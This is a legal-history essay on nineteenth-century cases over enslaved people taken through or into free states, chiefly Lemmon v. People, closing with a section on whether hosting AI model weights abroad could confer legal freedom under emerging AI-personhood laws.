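Lemmon's lawyers argued that "introduced or brought" meant brought in to stay. This is a fair reading in ordinary speech, where we wouldn't say that a traveller changing planes with a bottle of brandy in her bag had imported it. But the legislature had once expressly exempted people passing through, which would have been unnecessary if the ban had never applied to them. Once it deleted the exemption, the ban applied to them in full. Paine thought that section 6 had narrowed the meaning of the words in section 1, and that they lost this narrower meaning when the legislature repealed section 6. In the New York Court of Appeals, Judge Hiram Denio also used the repealed sections to interpret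 the remaining ones. He concluded that the result was as plain as if the legislature had expressly freed any slave whose owner was only passing through.

Charles O'Conor, who argued the owner's side on appeal, tried to revive the narrower reading, that carrying someone through the state was not bringing him into it. He pointed out that an owner who recaptured a runaway in Vermont could take him home through New York. The example proves little, because the statute had a separate exception for fugitives. Even Judge Thomas Clerke, who voted for the owner in 1860, found the wording too plain for doubt.

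### Justice Paine and the law of nations

Paine had expected an easy case until Lemmon's lawyers showed him decisions from Indiana and Illinois. In the 1829 Indiana case, a Virginian named Sewall claimed he was taking his slaves to Missouri. The judge freed them on learning that Sewall was really going to settle in Illinois, a free state, but remarked that a genuine traveller between slave states could have kept them. The Illinois court had gone further and protected a slaveholder's rights during an actual transit. Shaw had expressly left the question of transit undecided in *Aves*.

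These decisions relied on the law of nations, under which a stranger could pass peacefully through a country with his property. In the Superior Court report, Paine accepted the rule but said that the writers who stated it had merchandise in mind. Unlike merchandise, enslaved people have rights of their own, and all people are free under the law of nature, on which those writers based the law of nations. Since New York had no law of slavery, the owner could appeal only to the law of nature, and if it gave her a right to cross the state, it gave the people with her an equal right to leave her.

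O'Conor later replied that the law of nature did not create property in cotton either. He argued that all ownership came from the law of some place, and that civilised countries recognised one another's rules. English courts had enforced contracts for the sale of slaves, so they could not have believed that natural law cancelled all property rights in slaves. This answers Paine's philosophy well, but it did not win the case. O'Conor admitted that a country receiving foreign property could decide how far to recognise the owner's title, and New York had decided not to recognise ownership of slaves.

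Paine also rejected Lemmon's plea of necessity. He agreed that a state could not refuse passage to travellers whom an overwhelming force, such as a storm, had driven into it, but Lemmon had not said what the necessity was. Missing a direct ship to Texas was not such a force. Even the decisions Lemmon cited accepted that a state could pass a law against bringing slaves in. Paine discharged all eight on 13 November.

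### A slaveholder already paid

Paine then led a collection to pay the Lemmons the full value of the people he had freed. In return, as Gordan recounts, the couple signed a bond on 24 November 1852. They promised that once the last possible court had decided the case, they would formally free the eight if Paine and two other New Yorkers, or any two of the three, asked them to. So even if the Lemmons had won on appeal, they would have had no lasting right to the eight, at least on paper.

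But by then the appeal mattered mainly to the states. The governors of Virginia and Georgia denounced Paine's decision. Virginia's legislature voted to pay lawyers to get it overturned, and in 1855 New York voted to pay for its defense. After *Dred Scott*, New York's legislators resolved that the state would not allow slavery within its borders "in any form, or under any pretence, or for any time."

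The appeal went first to the state's Supreme Court, which despite its name was not New York's highest court. In May 1857, Justice Mitchell asked whether the dispute was real or the parties had made it up to settle an abstract question. Jay returned in October to argue that the bond had turned the case into a political quarrel between two states. The judges went ahead because the Lemmons had not yet freed anyone and so still had a legal interest.

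In December, the judges upheld Paine's order with one dissent. Mitchell's short opinion held that the legislature had meant to exclude slavery completely and could do so under its power to protect public order and welfare. He added that the ban did not interfere with interstate commerce because the Lemmons' voyage had ended when they landed.

### O'Conor's case for the owner

The Court of Appeals heard the case in January 1860. O'Conor, one of the two leading lawyers in New York, appeared for Virginia, and the other, William Evarts, appeared for New York with Joseph Blunt. O'Conor spent part of his argument claiming that slavery was just because Black people could not sustain a civilised society without white rule. Clerke complained that debate about the morality of slavery did not help the court decide anything. O'Conor's legal argument, as the New York Court of Appeals report sets it out,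 had four main steps:

1. Slavery had been lawful in colonial New York, and judges had no power to abolish it. Only the legislature could take away an owner's rights.
2. Before the resolution of 1857, the legislature had not denied citizens of other states a passage with their slaves.
3. If it had tried to, it had regulated commerce between the states, which the Constitution left to Congress alone.
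4. Such a law also denied the Lemmons the "privileges and immunities" that the Constitution secured to citizens of each state in every other.

O'Conor read the privileges and immunities clause as exempting people who were merely passing through a state from its local power. Friendly nations let strangers cross their territory as a courtesy, and he argued that the Constitution had turned this comity into a right. On the usual view, the clause stopped New York from treating a Virginian worse than a New Yorker. O'Conor thought this too weak, because New York could still burden visitors as heavily as it liked if it burdened its own people equally. The free states could then, he said, shut slaveholders up in their own states as effectively as slaves.

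He also imagined a state that abolished marriage and declared any wife free of her husband if he brought her there. He argued that if New York could free slaves whose owner was only changing ships, another state could dissolve a visitor's marriage.

Evarts answered, much as Shaw had, that New York recognised foreign marriages because it had marriage itself, but would not let a man keep several wives there just because his home state allowed it. The example of the abolished marriage is still uncomfortable, because a state without marriage could use the same reasoning to refuse to recognise foreign marriages. The example shows that letting each state control personal status had risks, but it does not prove that the privileges and immunities clause took that control away.

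Evarts also warned that New York could not recognise slavery only in part. He argued that if a creditor sued Mrs. Lemmon during her stay, the sheriff would have to sell the slaves, and if she died, a New York court would have to distribute them. A baby born to one of them in Carlisle Street would be both a native New Yorker and a slave. He concluded that the state must grant "everything or nothing". This overstated the difficulty, since for twenty-four years New York had let visitors keep slaves without giving them a legal means of compelling obedience. But New York had chosen this compromise and was free to end it.

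### Denio on comity and the fugitive clause

The judges affirmed Paine's order by five votes to three in March 1860. Denio needed only the act of 1841 to reject the comity argument, whereas Shaw had needed a long argument to show why Massachusetts should not extend comity to the Slaters. Courts applied another state's law, Denio wrote, because they presumed that their own legislature wanted them to, and they could not presume this after the legislature had expressly refused. There might be strong reasons for states in a union to accommodate one another, but lawyers had to present them to the legislature.

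Denio then turned to the fugitive clause of the Constitution. O'Conor had not claimed that the eight were runaways, but Denio thought the clause showed what the framers believed. They knew of *Somerset*, and they expected several northern states to end slavery. They provided for the return of fugitives because they assumed that a slave who reached a free state would otherwise be free there, even if the owner had not agreed to the journey. An owner who brought a slave in by choice had an even weaker claim, because she could have avoided the risk by leaving the slave at home, whereas she could not always prevent an escape.

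This inference is persuasive but not conclusive. As Curtis had argued in Boston, the framers might have said nothing about travellers because they trusted the states to be courteous. Even so, O'Conor could not derive an enforceable right from their silence.

### A claim without a time limit

Denio held that the Privileges and Immunities Clause gave a Virginian in New York only the rights of a New Yorker. New York did not enforce gambling contracts or loans above seven per cent interest, and a visitor could not enforce one made there by showing that it was lawful in his home state. A New Yorker who brought slaves into the state would lose them, so Mrs. Lemmon lost hers too.

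He then reasoned that O'Conor's argument proved too much. The clause did not mention the length or purpose of a visit, and the rights it secured were "permanent and absolute". If it obliged New York to respect Mrs. Lemmon's title for a night, it obliged the state to do so for as long as she chose to stay. Because owners can use and sell what they own, she could also put her slaves to work in New York and perhaps sell them to any other visitor from a slave state.

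O'Conor had tried to prevent this objection by arguing that a Virginian who stopped for longer than "the reasonable halt of a wayfarer" became a citizen of New York and lost the protection of the clause. But a sojourner, such as a Virginia merchant on a buying trip, does not become a New Yorker. If the clause protected him as a citizen of Virginia on the first day, it is hard to see why it would stop protecting him on the tenth. Shaw had raised the same difficulty about comity in *Aves*, and the Constitution specified no number of days for judges to apply.

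Denio conceded that New York could not keep citizens of other states from entering or leaving. The Lemmons had always been free to continue to Texas, but they could not use force to take the eight people with them.

### Commerce, coasting ships and storms

Denio found the commerce question harder. The U.S. Supreme Court had recently struck down taxes that New York and Massachusetts imposed on passengers arriving by sea, because the taxes regulated foreign and interstate commerce directly. Denio distinguished these cases from one in which Delaware had allowed a company to dam a navigable creek to drain a marsh. Chief Justice John Marshall upheld that law, although it interfered with boats, because it aimed to protect public health and Congress had made no rule about such creeks.

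Denio reasoned that New York's ban on slavery was like the dam, because it affected some travellers but was not meant to regulate trade. He was willing to assume that carrying slaves between states was commerce and that Congress could protect it. But Congress had regulated only voyages in coasting vessels, ships licensed to trade between American ports. It had made no rule for people who landed in one state to begin a second voyage. If Congress later made such a rule, New York's ban might have to give way.

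Congress had already regulated the carrying of slaves along the coast. The 1807 act that banned the foreign slave trade required captains of larger coasting ships to list the slaves on board and to obtain a permit before landing them. The reporter of Paine's decision printed these sections after the opinion. The permit seems to have been a check against smuggling, because the captain and the owner or shipper had to swear that the slaves had not come from abroad since 1808. O'Conor could have argued that a federal permit to land slaves implied a right to keep them afterwards, but Congress probably did not intend that.

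On Denio's reasoning, the Lemmons might have kept the eight slaves if they had found a ship that stopped at New York on its way to Texas and had stayed aboard. He was "not prepared to say" that a judge could free slaves from a coasting vessel passing through the state's waters, or slaves who came ashore because of an accident or a storm. An owner forced ashore would not have "brought" her slaves into New York in the statute's sense, because she had not chosen to land.

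Judge William Wright also thought the statute probably did not apply to a ship in distress. The court did not have to decide this, and the official summary lists the question as open. The answer was less obvious than the two judges made it sound. Even if the statute did not free people from a wrecked ship, someone could still ask a New York judge for habeas corpus on their behalf, and the owner would have to name a law that allowed her to hold them.

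### Where Wright went further

Denio thought New York's law was valid because Congress had not legislated on the subject. Wright thought Congress could never override it. Under his view, a federal act giving slaveholders safe passage through New York would have been void. Gillman and colleagues call Denio's the majority opinion, but three of the five judges in the majority are listed as concurring after Wright's opinion, and the official summary attributes Wright's broader view of commerce to them.

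Wright relied on Chief Justice Taney's 1841 statement in *Groves v. Slaughter* that each state could decide whether to let anyone bring slaves in from another state, "either for sale or for any other purpose", and that Congress could not control the decision. Wright dismissed nearly everything in *Dred Scott* as unnecessary to the judgment, except Missouri's right to determine the status of people within its borders.

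Wright also said that the eight would have been free without any statute about transit. New York's policy was to suppress the relation of owner and slave, and it would partly fail if courts upheld that relation for anyone. He reasoned that if the state had to let a Virginia lady pass with her household, it would also have to let a slave trader march a gang of captives through. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about ships in distress, since a policy of never upholding slavery would seem to apply to them too.

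### The dissents

Clerke had voted to uphold Paine's order when the case was before the state Supreme Court, but he now said that Paine's reasoning had misled him. He accepted that independent nations could refuse to treat slaves as property. But he thought the American states had agreed to treat them as property in the Constitution, which counted slaves for representation, provided for the return of runaways and, according to *Dred Scott*, recognised slaves as property. He reasoned that a nation that seized a traveller's goods risked war, and that because the states had given up war against one another, their courts had to protect the traveller instead.

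Clerke also drew on the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution. They promised people free movement between states and barred a state from stopping an owner who took property to the state where he lived. The Constitution was meant to form a "more perfect union", so Clerke could not believe that it gave travellers less. Wright replied that the framers had dropped the passage on free movement and trade when they gave Congress power over commerce and provided for the return of fugitives. The property provision would in any case have fitted the Lemmons poorly, because they were taking slaves from their home state to one where they did not yet live.

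The Constitution acknowledged that some states treated people as property, but it does not follow, as Clerke's argument requires, that every other state had agreed to do the same. Even in the passage Clerke quoted, Taney left the treatment of Black people "altogether with the several States", except for the protection of owners' rights.

Clerke's right of transit covered only an owner who did not intend to stay "a moment longer" than the journey required. He accepted that someone who stopped even briefly on business came under New York law. He would therefore have let the Lemmons go on to Texas, but Mary Slater would still have lost Med in Boston under his rule.

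Only one of the eight judges found a constitutional right to cross New York with slaves. The other two dissenters did not decide the question. Chief Judge Comstock had not had time to study the case but was not prepared to call the law valid. Judge Selden called the law a "gross violation" of justice and comity but was not ready to hold it void.

### Passage through Illinois and Louisiana

Paine had worried most about *Willard v. People*, an 1843 Illinois decision. A Louisiana woman was travelling home from Kentucky through Illinois with an enslaved woman, who escaped. Willard hid her, and the state prosecuted him under a law against harbouring slaves, which carried a fine of up to $500 or up to six months in jail. He argued that he had not harboured a slave, because the woman he hid had become free when she entered Illinois, whose constitution provided that nobody could introduce slavery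 there.

The Illinois court rejected this defence, holding that passing through the state did not introduce slavery there and that it would be "startling" to deny neighbours a courtesy that foreign nations would hardly refuse. Ten years earlier, in *Julia v. McKinney*, Missouri's Judge McGirk had taken a similar view of Illinois, protecting travellers who kept moving.

*Willard* helped the Lemmons less than it first appears to, because the Illinois judges, as quoted in the Superior Court report, said that every state "may or may not, as it chooses" recognise such a right of passage. They found Illinois's choice in its criminal code, which punished people who hid slaves belonging to residents of other states. New York had made the opposite choice in 1841. The Illinois court also mentioned the privileges and immunities clause, but Paine doubted that the judge had thought about it carefully.

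Even Louisiana, a slave state, did not regard transit as a constitutional right when it wanted to keep certain slaves out. Its law prohibited bringing in slaves who had committed capital crimes elsewhere, and in 1841 the state prosecuted William Williams for arriving with twenty-four such people from Virginia. Williams said he was only taking them to Texas. The attorney general argued that merely bringing them into the state broke the law, and the court agreed, reading the ban to cover transit as New York did with its own. The court confiscated all twenty-four and fined Williams.

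### Jane Johnson and Passmore Williamson

In July 1855 John Wheeler, the U.S. minister to Nicaragua, was travelling through Philadelphia with Jane Johnson and her two sons, whom he held as slaves. Pennsylvania had repealed its exemption for visiting slaveholders in 1847. Passmore Williamson, an abolitionist, told Johnson aboard a boat at the wharf that state law made her free, and she left with her children.

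Wheeler then tried to recover them through habeas corpus. Judge John Kane of the federal district court ordered Williamson to produce the three. Williamson answered that they had never been in his custody. Kane treated this answer as evasive and jailed him for contempt, and Williamson spent about three months in prison. Gordan calls the proceeding "perverse" because the writ existed to release prisoners, and Wheeler wanted to use it to return three people to slavery.

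Kane also said he knew of no Pennsylvania statute that took away a traveller's property because the traveller had found it convenient to cross the state, and he doubted that a federal court could treat such a statute as valid. The first remark is hard to reconcile with the act of 1780, since the legislature had removed its exception for visitors. The second went further than *Willard*, because it implied that a state could not refuse passage even by statute. Kane did not need to settle the point to punish Williamson for a false answer, but slaveholders now had a federal judge's support.

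### The second decision that Lincoln expected

Three days after *Dred Scott*, the *Albany Evening Journal* predicted that the Supreme Court would use the Lemmon case to rule that owners could lawfully hold slaves in free states. Abraham Lincoln gave a similar warning in a speech at Springfield, Illinois, in June 1858, saying he expected a second decision declaring that the Constitution did not allow a state to exclude slavery. According to Gillman and colleagues, Lincoln thought the Court might let owners bring slaves into a free state permanently.

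They had reasons for this fear. Taney had held that Congress could not take away a citizen's slaves merely because he had brought them into a territory, and the same reasoning seemed to apply to a state legislature that did this to a visitor. Nelson had also pointed to transit as a possible limit on each state's control over slavery.

The law was less favourable to owners than the newspapers suggested. Taney had relied on the Fifth Amendment, which then limited only the federal government. To apply his reasoning to New York, the Court would have needed another clause, such as one O'Conor had offered. Taney would also have had to explain away what he wrote in 1841 about each state's right to keep slaves out.

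A narrow ruling like Clerke's was a more realistic danger than one granting a general right to settle with slaves, but Denio had shown how the first might lead to the second. If Mrs. Lemmon's right to cross New York came from her citizenship of Virginia, the Court would have struggled to explain why that right ended after a night, a month or a year.

The Lemmons appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices had lacked jurisdiction in *Strader* because no federal law governed the dispute, but here New York's judges had rejected a claim based directly on the Constitution. The justices might still have asked, as Mitchell had, what the Lemmons stood to gain, since they had already received their money. The historian William Wiecek, quoted by Gordan, writes that the appeal caused panic among antislavery writers. The Civil War began before the Court could hear the case.

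## The same journeys under different rules

If the Lemmons had changed ships in New York in 1840 instead of 1852, they could have taken all eight people on to Texas. The table below compares five journeys under the main rules. In each journey, a slaveholder from a slave state takes or sends an enslaved adult to a free state without intending to leave that person there.

In the Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts columns, a court of that state hears the case while the person is still there. In the Missouri columns, a Missouri court hears it after the person arrives from Illinois. In the Supreme Court column, the person is still on free soil in the first three journeys and has returned to Missouri in the last two. The visit lasts four months, the short trips are for jobs that an owner who stays at home hires the person out to do, and the posting is an army officer's.

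| Journey | Pennsylvania, 1780–1847 | New York, 1817–1841 | New York, after 1841 | Massachusetts, after 1836 | Missouri, 1824–1852 | Missouri, after 1852 | U.S. Supreme Court, after 1857 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A night between ships | Not free | Not free | Free | Undecided | Not free | Not free | Undecided |
| A visit of several months with a personal attendant | Not free | Not free | Free | Free | Free | Not free | Undecided |
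| Repeated stays of under six months, broken by a day outside the state | Not free | Undecided | Free | Free | Free | Not free | Undecided |
| Short working trips, then return | Undecided | Undecided | Free | Free | Free | Not free | Not free |
| A posting of two years, then return | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free | Not free | Not free |

### Results that need explaining

Pennsylvania's act let a visitor keep a valet for six months. Missouri's judges before 1852 were more generous to the servant. They excused only travellers who stopped in Illinois out of necessity, so an owner who spent four months there for pleasure would probably have lost the valet. This stricter rule came from their reading of the Illinois constitution.

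The Illinois ban on hiring slaves from other states also explains why Missouri's courts freed people who had made short working trips there, while Kentucky's courts did not free Graham's musicians after similar trips to Ohio and Indiana.

Pennsylvania's act is also hard to apply to working trips. It exempted only domestic slaves who attended a traveller or sojourner, and a fiddler whose owner stayed in Maryland was not attending anyone. Under that wording he should have become free on arrival, months before the valet, but Pennsylvania's judges do not seem to have ruled on such a trip. New York's exemption raised the same doubt, because it covered owners who were themselves visiting or passing through. It is also unclear whether separate stays in New York were added together towards the nine months.

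One Massachusetts cell is undecided because Shaw did not rule on owners who had to cross a free state to reach another slave state. His reasoning suggests that the enslaved person would go free, since no Massachusetts law authorised an owner to detain them, whether for a summer or one night.

The table lists some Supreme Court outcomes as undecided because Justice Nelson left open whether slaveholders had a right to take enslaved people into or through free states. His reservation covered travel for business or federal duties but not family holidays, so Mary Slater might have lost her claim to Med even if the Court had later recognised such a right.

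### Four variables

Length of stay, purpose, the owner's consent and the forum (the state whose court decides the case) can each change the result while the other three stay the same.

Only length of stay distinguished the two Pennsylvania cases. Simmons's servant became free after more than ten months in Philadelphia, while the owner of Magdalen and Zare moved them out of the state about a week before the limit. In Massachusetts, the length of Med's stay made no difference to her case.

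In Kentucky, the owner's purpose mattered more. Two weeks in Ohio could free a woman if her owner had sent her to live there, but not if he had sent her to nurse his daughter. Pennsylvania's 1788 amendment similarly distinguished settlers from visitors.

Consent meant the owner's consent to the journey. Louise Weinberg (1997), in *Methodological Interventions and the Slavery Cases; or, Night-Thoughts of a Legal Realist*, cites *Louis v. Cabarrus* (1834), in which Louisiana's judges set aside a verdict for the enslaved plaintiff because they wanted clearer evidence that the owner had agreed to the stay in a free state. Under this rule, two people could spend the same year in the same Ohio town, and only the one whose owner had agreed would be free in New Orleans. Weinberg suggests that some southern courts were really protecting the owner's will, which would explain why they freed people in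 one case and refused to in another.

The forum mattered most when two courts considered the same person. In *Maria v. Kirby* (1851), Kentucky's highest court held that the plaintiff was a slave, although a Pennsylvania court had already declared her free on habeas corpus. Weinberg notes that the judges relied on a difference between the parties in the two cases and left open what they would do if the parties had been the same. Two years earlier, in *Collins v. America*, the same court had left open whether it would respect such a judgment from a free state.

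These variables do not explain why the two Missouri columns differ, because the journeys and the forum are the same in both. Mississippi's rule changed even faster. In 1858 its highest court accepted that Indiana law had freed people whom an owner had sent there for that purpose. A year later, in *Mitchell v. Wells*, it no longer treated an owner's consent to both the journey and the freedom as enough. It refused to recognise the freedom of a woman whose owner, who was also her father, had taken her to Ohio and freed her, and it did not let her inherit from him.

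### Evading the rules

A fixed time limit was the easiest rule to evade, because owners knew when they had to leave. After 1821, a visiting owner could start a new six-month period in Pennsylvania with a short absence, but risked a £75 penalty under the 1788 amendment.

Owners who had come to stay needed a different method. The Cook family moved from the District of Columbia to Pennsylvania with Hannah Hall, whom they held as a slave. They claimed that she had orally agreed to serve them for seven years, the legal maximum, in return for her freedom. The court did not believe them, and freed her in 1832 because they had intended to live in the state permanently.

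Owners could evade Kentucky's rule in another way. Because the result depended on the owner's purpose, a careful owner could write down a temporary purpose before the journey, and the enslaved person would have trouble disproving it. Missouri's judges before 1852 were harder to mislead because they looked at what owners did. Neither Edmund Melvin's packed wagon nor Lucinda Carrington's stated plans for Julia helped the owner's case.

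Massachusetts after 1836 and New York after 1841 gave visiting owners no grace period. An owner could still disclaim ownership, as Mary Taylor did, or count on a servant's reluctance to abandon her family. But the surest method was to leave before anyone asked a judge for a writ. Once Missouri changed its rule, an owner who got home to St. Louis had nothing more to fear from Illinois law. The strict northern rules therefore gave owners a reason to leave quickly, and protected enslaved people best in places like Boston, where abolitionists watched for new arrivals.

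### What a traveller could know in advance

A genuine visitor to Pennsylvania could predict when the state's limit would take effect by counting the days. The limit was less predictable for someone like Pierce Butler, who thought he was a sojourner until a jury found that he was a resident.

New York's rule after 1841 was simpler, but people could follow it only if they had heard of it. In a memoir quoted by Gordan, Justice Paine's brother wrote that the Lemmons' property had been "in ignorance forfeited to the law." According to Weinberg, New York businessmen raised $5,000 to compensate the Lemmons.

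Well-informed southerners knew of the danger by then. Henry Clay of Kentucky, arguing in Congress for the Fugitive Slave Bill, complained that a slaveholder could no longer travel in a free state with a servant "in any degree of safety", however short the stay. Wong reports that Clay considered this the most insulting form of abolitionist activity. Clay exaggerated a little, since Illinois still punished people who hid a traveller's slaves.

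An enslaved traveller also needed to know the rule, because she had to decide whether to leave or to go home with her owner. Pennsylvania counted months, so she could work out when she would become free, though she had to be able to prove when she had arrived. Missouri's old rule seemed just as dependable to the Scotts, who came back under it in 1840 and sued under it in 1846. They could not have known that the judges would abandon it in 1852 and apply the new rule to them. Connecticut's rule was the least predictable, because the court freed Nancy Jackson after two years without saying when she had become free.

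### Between a night and a lifetime

Judges with opposing views on slavery agreed that no principled line separated a short stay from a long one. Shaw and Denio used this argument to deny visiting slaveholders any right to hold people in slavery in the judges' own states, and Judge Scott used it in *Scott v. Emerson* to reject Dred Scott's claim to freedom. At most, the argument shows that short and long stays should have the same legal result, without showing whether that result should be freedom or slavery.

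Legislatures set time limits of six months in Pennsylvania, nine months in New York and a year in Virginia. Pennsylvania wanted to let slaveholders visit without letting them settle slaves in the state. A time limit served that aim and was easier to apply than a test of the owner's intentions. Six months was arbitrary only in the way a voting age of eighteen is, in that a slightly different number would also have worked.

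A six-month limit fits that aim well, but the Pennsylvania court's way of counting the six months does not. An owner who kept a cook in Philadelphia for five years, apart from a day in New Jersey every few months, was hardly a visitor in the ordinary sense.

The limit also makes sense only if the aim is to prevent settlement. Shaw instead freed Med because Massachusetts law gave nobody authority to hold a slave. If that is right, an owner has no more authority on the first day than on the two-hundredth. A legislature might still allow a grace period to keep the peace with neighbouring states, but that would be an exception to the principle.

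Judges could also draw a line without choosing a number of days. Missouri's old rule depended on whether the journey required the delay, and Judge Clerke's dissent in *Lemmon* would have protected only an owner who stayed no longer than she had to. A passenger waiting for a ship is in a different position from a family on holiday, even if both stay for two nights. Denio could fairly object that the Constitution set no number of days. Judge Scott had less excuse, because Missouri's rule had never required one.

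The reason Missouri gave in 1852 applies to every row of the table, since the length of a stay in Illinois does not change the force of Illinois law in Missouri. But the same reason seems to count against *Merry v. Tiffin* (1827), in which Missouri's judges freed a man called John because he was born on free soil in Illinois, although he had spent thirty-six years in servitude. If Missouri could disregard the law that freed Dred Scott in Illinois, it is hard to see why it had to respect the law that made John free at birth.

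### How scholars classify the cases

Paul Finkelman (1981), in *An Imperfect Union*, made comity the subject's organising idea. Wong credits him with first cataloguing the lawsuits. Finkelman divides the period into two phases, while the historian Don Fehrenbacher divides it into three. In Weinberg's summary of the usual account, courts in the North and South respected each other's laws until the early 1830s and then gradually stopped. Finkelman concludes that by the outbreak of the Civil War, only Kentucky in the South and Illinois in the North still extended comity.

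Weinberg also uses three phases, but she doubts that the first was a period of mutual comity. In her view, courts everywhere freed people whose owners had settled on free soil but made an exception for brief stays, because Northern and Southern judges still believed that people could be property. The table supports her at the extremes. Before 1841, Pennsylvania, New York and Missouri all freed the servant after a two-year posting, and none freed the servant who spent a night between ships. Her account does not explain well why they differed over the four-month visit. Her phases also describe changes in judges' thinking, but legislators ended the visitors' exemptions in New York and Pennsylvania.

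She also argues that southern judges faced a conflict within their own law, between slavery and a real attachment to liberty, and that a stay in the North was only one of several grounds on which they could free someone. In 1835, for example, South Carolina's judges considered a will that freed a man's slaves, although state law prohibited emancipation by will. They ordered the executors to take the people to free territory and carry out the will there. This is good evidence that the judges would look for a way to free people even when no other state had a claim on the court.

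Scholars also disagree about when southern courts changed. Finkelman finds them becoming intransigent in the 1830s, earlier than Weinberg does. A. E. Keir Nash objects to generalising about the South at all, and names eight slave states, including Texas, Tennessee and Kentucky, that he thinks do not fit the pattern.

Kentucky's decisions support Nash. Since 1820, its courts had distinguished between visiting a free state and living in one. In 1848 the court recognised the freedom of someone who had lived in Ohio for two years, and in *Collins v. America* in 1849 it ruled against a woman who had only made short visits. Weinberg describes this as a sudden reversal, but both results follow from the earlier distinction.

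Another disagreement is over whether the Supreme Court restored the right of transit in *Dred Scott*. According to Weinberg, Finkelman writes that it did. Taney's reasoning about property might have led the Court to that conclusion, but Nelson expressly said that the question was not before the Court, so it is more accurate to call the question undecided in 1857.

Wong classifies the people instead of the states. Her "traveling slaves" were neither fugitives nor free, and she examines what they had to claim to win. A woman in a northern court often had to show that she had not run away, while in a southern court she had to accept that slavery was lawful in general to argue that her own enslavement was not. Wong is sometimes less precise about the doctrine. She attributes Med's freedom partly to "extended residence" in Massachusetts, but Med was there on a summer visit and Shaw did not require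 residence. A review of her book in Commonplace praises her for showing how abolitionists built an "invented tradition" that English air freed slaves immediately, a claim that later decisions did not support.

Legal theorists have asked whether modern methods for choosing between two states' laws would have handled these cases better. Harold Horowitz argued in 1970 that the judges had often reached reasonable accommodations, such as the Illinois decision allowing the prosecution of a man who hid a traveller's slave. Weinberg (2002), in *Of Theory and Theodicy*, replies that a neutral method gives slavery and freedom equal standing and can easily select slavery. One such method, interest analysis, asks which states have a policy at stake. If owner and slave both have their home in Missouri, only Missouri seems to have a policy at stake, so its slave law applies, whereas Missouri's judges,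 who had no such method, freed Rachel in 1836.

Weinberg admits that her usual recommendation, that each court prefer its own state's law, does no better. It would free people in Boston and New York and re-enslave them in St. Louis, much as the courts were doing by the late 1850s.

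## Whether routing or hosting model weights could make an AI system free

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that people can copy and run on suitable computers. Companies send weights across borders and run them on rented machines in several countries. If one country decided that certain AI systems were persons whom nobody could own, a foreign company running such a system on a rented server there might be in the same position as Mary Slater when she took Med to Boston.

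The company might also only send its model through that country's networks on the way to somewhere else. This is routing, whereas hosting means storing weights or running them on machines in the country. To show that routing or hosting had freed an AI system, an advocate would need six premises:

1. The forum treats the AI system as a person whom nobody can own.
2. The presence of the weights counts as the presence of that person.
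3. The stay meets the forum's threshold.
4. The owner sent the weights there voluntarily.
5. Someone can petition for the AI system, and a court can give a remedy.
6. The result survives the removal of the weights.

Writers on AI personhood often mention slavery, but nobody seems to have applied the transit and residence cases to model weights. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, come close when they use *Dred Scott* as an example of conflict between neighbouring states that disagree about who is a person. How each of the old rules would apply to weights must therefore be inferred.

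The comparison is also limited because Med and the Scotts were human beings, whatever the law called them, and nobody knows whether any AI system has interests of its own. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) calls the analogy between emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous" because it can trivialise what people achieved in winning human rights.

### The law on AI personhood in late 2026

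No country is known to treat an AI system as a person in its own right. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that AI systems were legally objects everywhere lawmakers or judges had considered the question. The closest thing to an exception is Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Alexander and colleagues could not tell what legal effect this had, and Chesterman treats it as a publicity stunt.

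Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, these laws stop any government body from recognising an AI system as a legal person.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered laws denying AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House approved such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He also wanted to stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their AI systems, for example after a self-driving car crashes.

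JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's legislature had passed a similar bill, SB 837. The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June, so it is unclear whether it had become law by then. Bills were also pending in South Carolina, Washington, Missouri and Ohio. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go beyond banning legal personhood and make a claim about AI systems themselves, declaring them "nonsentient".

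The Regulatory Review essay objects that these laws close the question permanently. That is slightly overstated, since a legislature can repeal its own statute, as New York repealed its nine-month allowance. But while such a law is in force, an advocate could not win in that state by showing that the weights had arrived there.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may seem a better forum. In June 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Article 14 would create the "automated company", which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary work. The company would pay for any damage these systems caused out of its own assets, according to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*.

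elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* described the result as a robot with legal personality. But the bill would give legal personality to the company, not to the software. As iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains, the company would hold the rights, duties and property, and a program such as ChatGPT would still have none.

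This difference is decisive because a free soil rule requires a person whom nobody can own, and people can own companies. An investor who holds all the shares in an automated company can sell it, close it or replace its software, and nobody would call this slavery.

Alexander and colleagues make a similar distinction between two kinds of legal person. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as companies, because they are useful, and it can abolish them. It recognises "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, because of what they already are, and no government may simply withdraw their rights, which include freedom from slavery. When a country makes a river a legal person, the person is really an organisation that acts for the river. Alexander and colleagues argue that the solution to slavery was to free the slaves themselves, and that creating companies to hold them would not have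 solved it.

The bill is also less radical than Milei's announcement suggested. He had described companies that could operate without human employees, but lawyers told Reuters in July 2026, in a report published by CNA, that each automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. However, iProfesional reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing boards made up of AI agents. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, said the party would amend the bill to require responsible humans.

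The bill has moved slowly. A first committee hearing in June ended without a report (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*), and senators reopened the debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). In December 2026, Argentina's Congress can consider only the eleven subjects the government has chosen. The companies bill is not among those listed in El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira, el gobierno convocó* (2026), so it is unlikely to become law before 2027.

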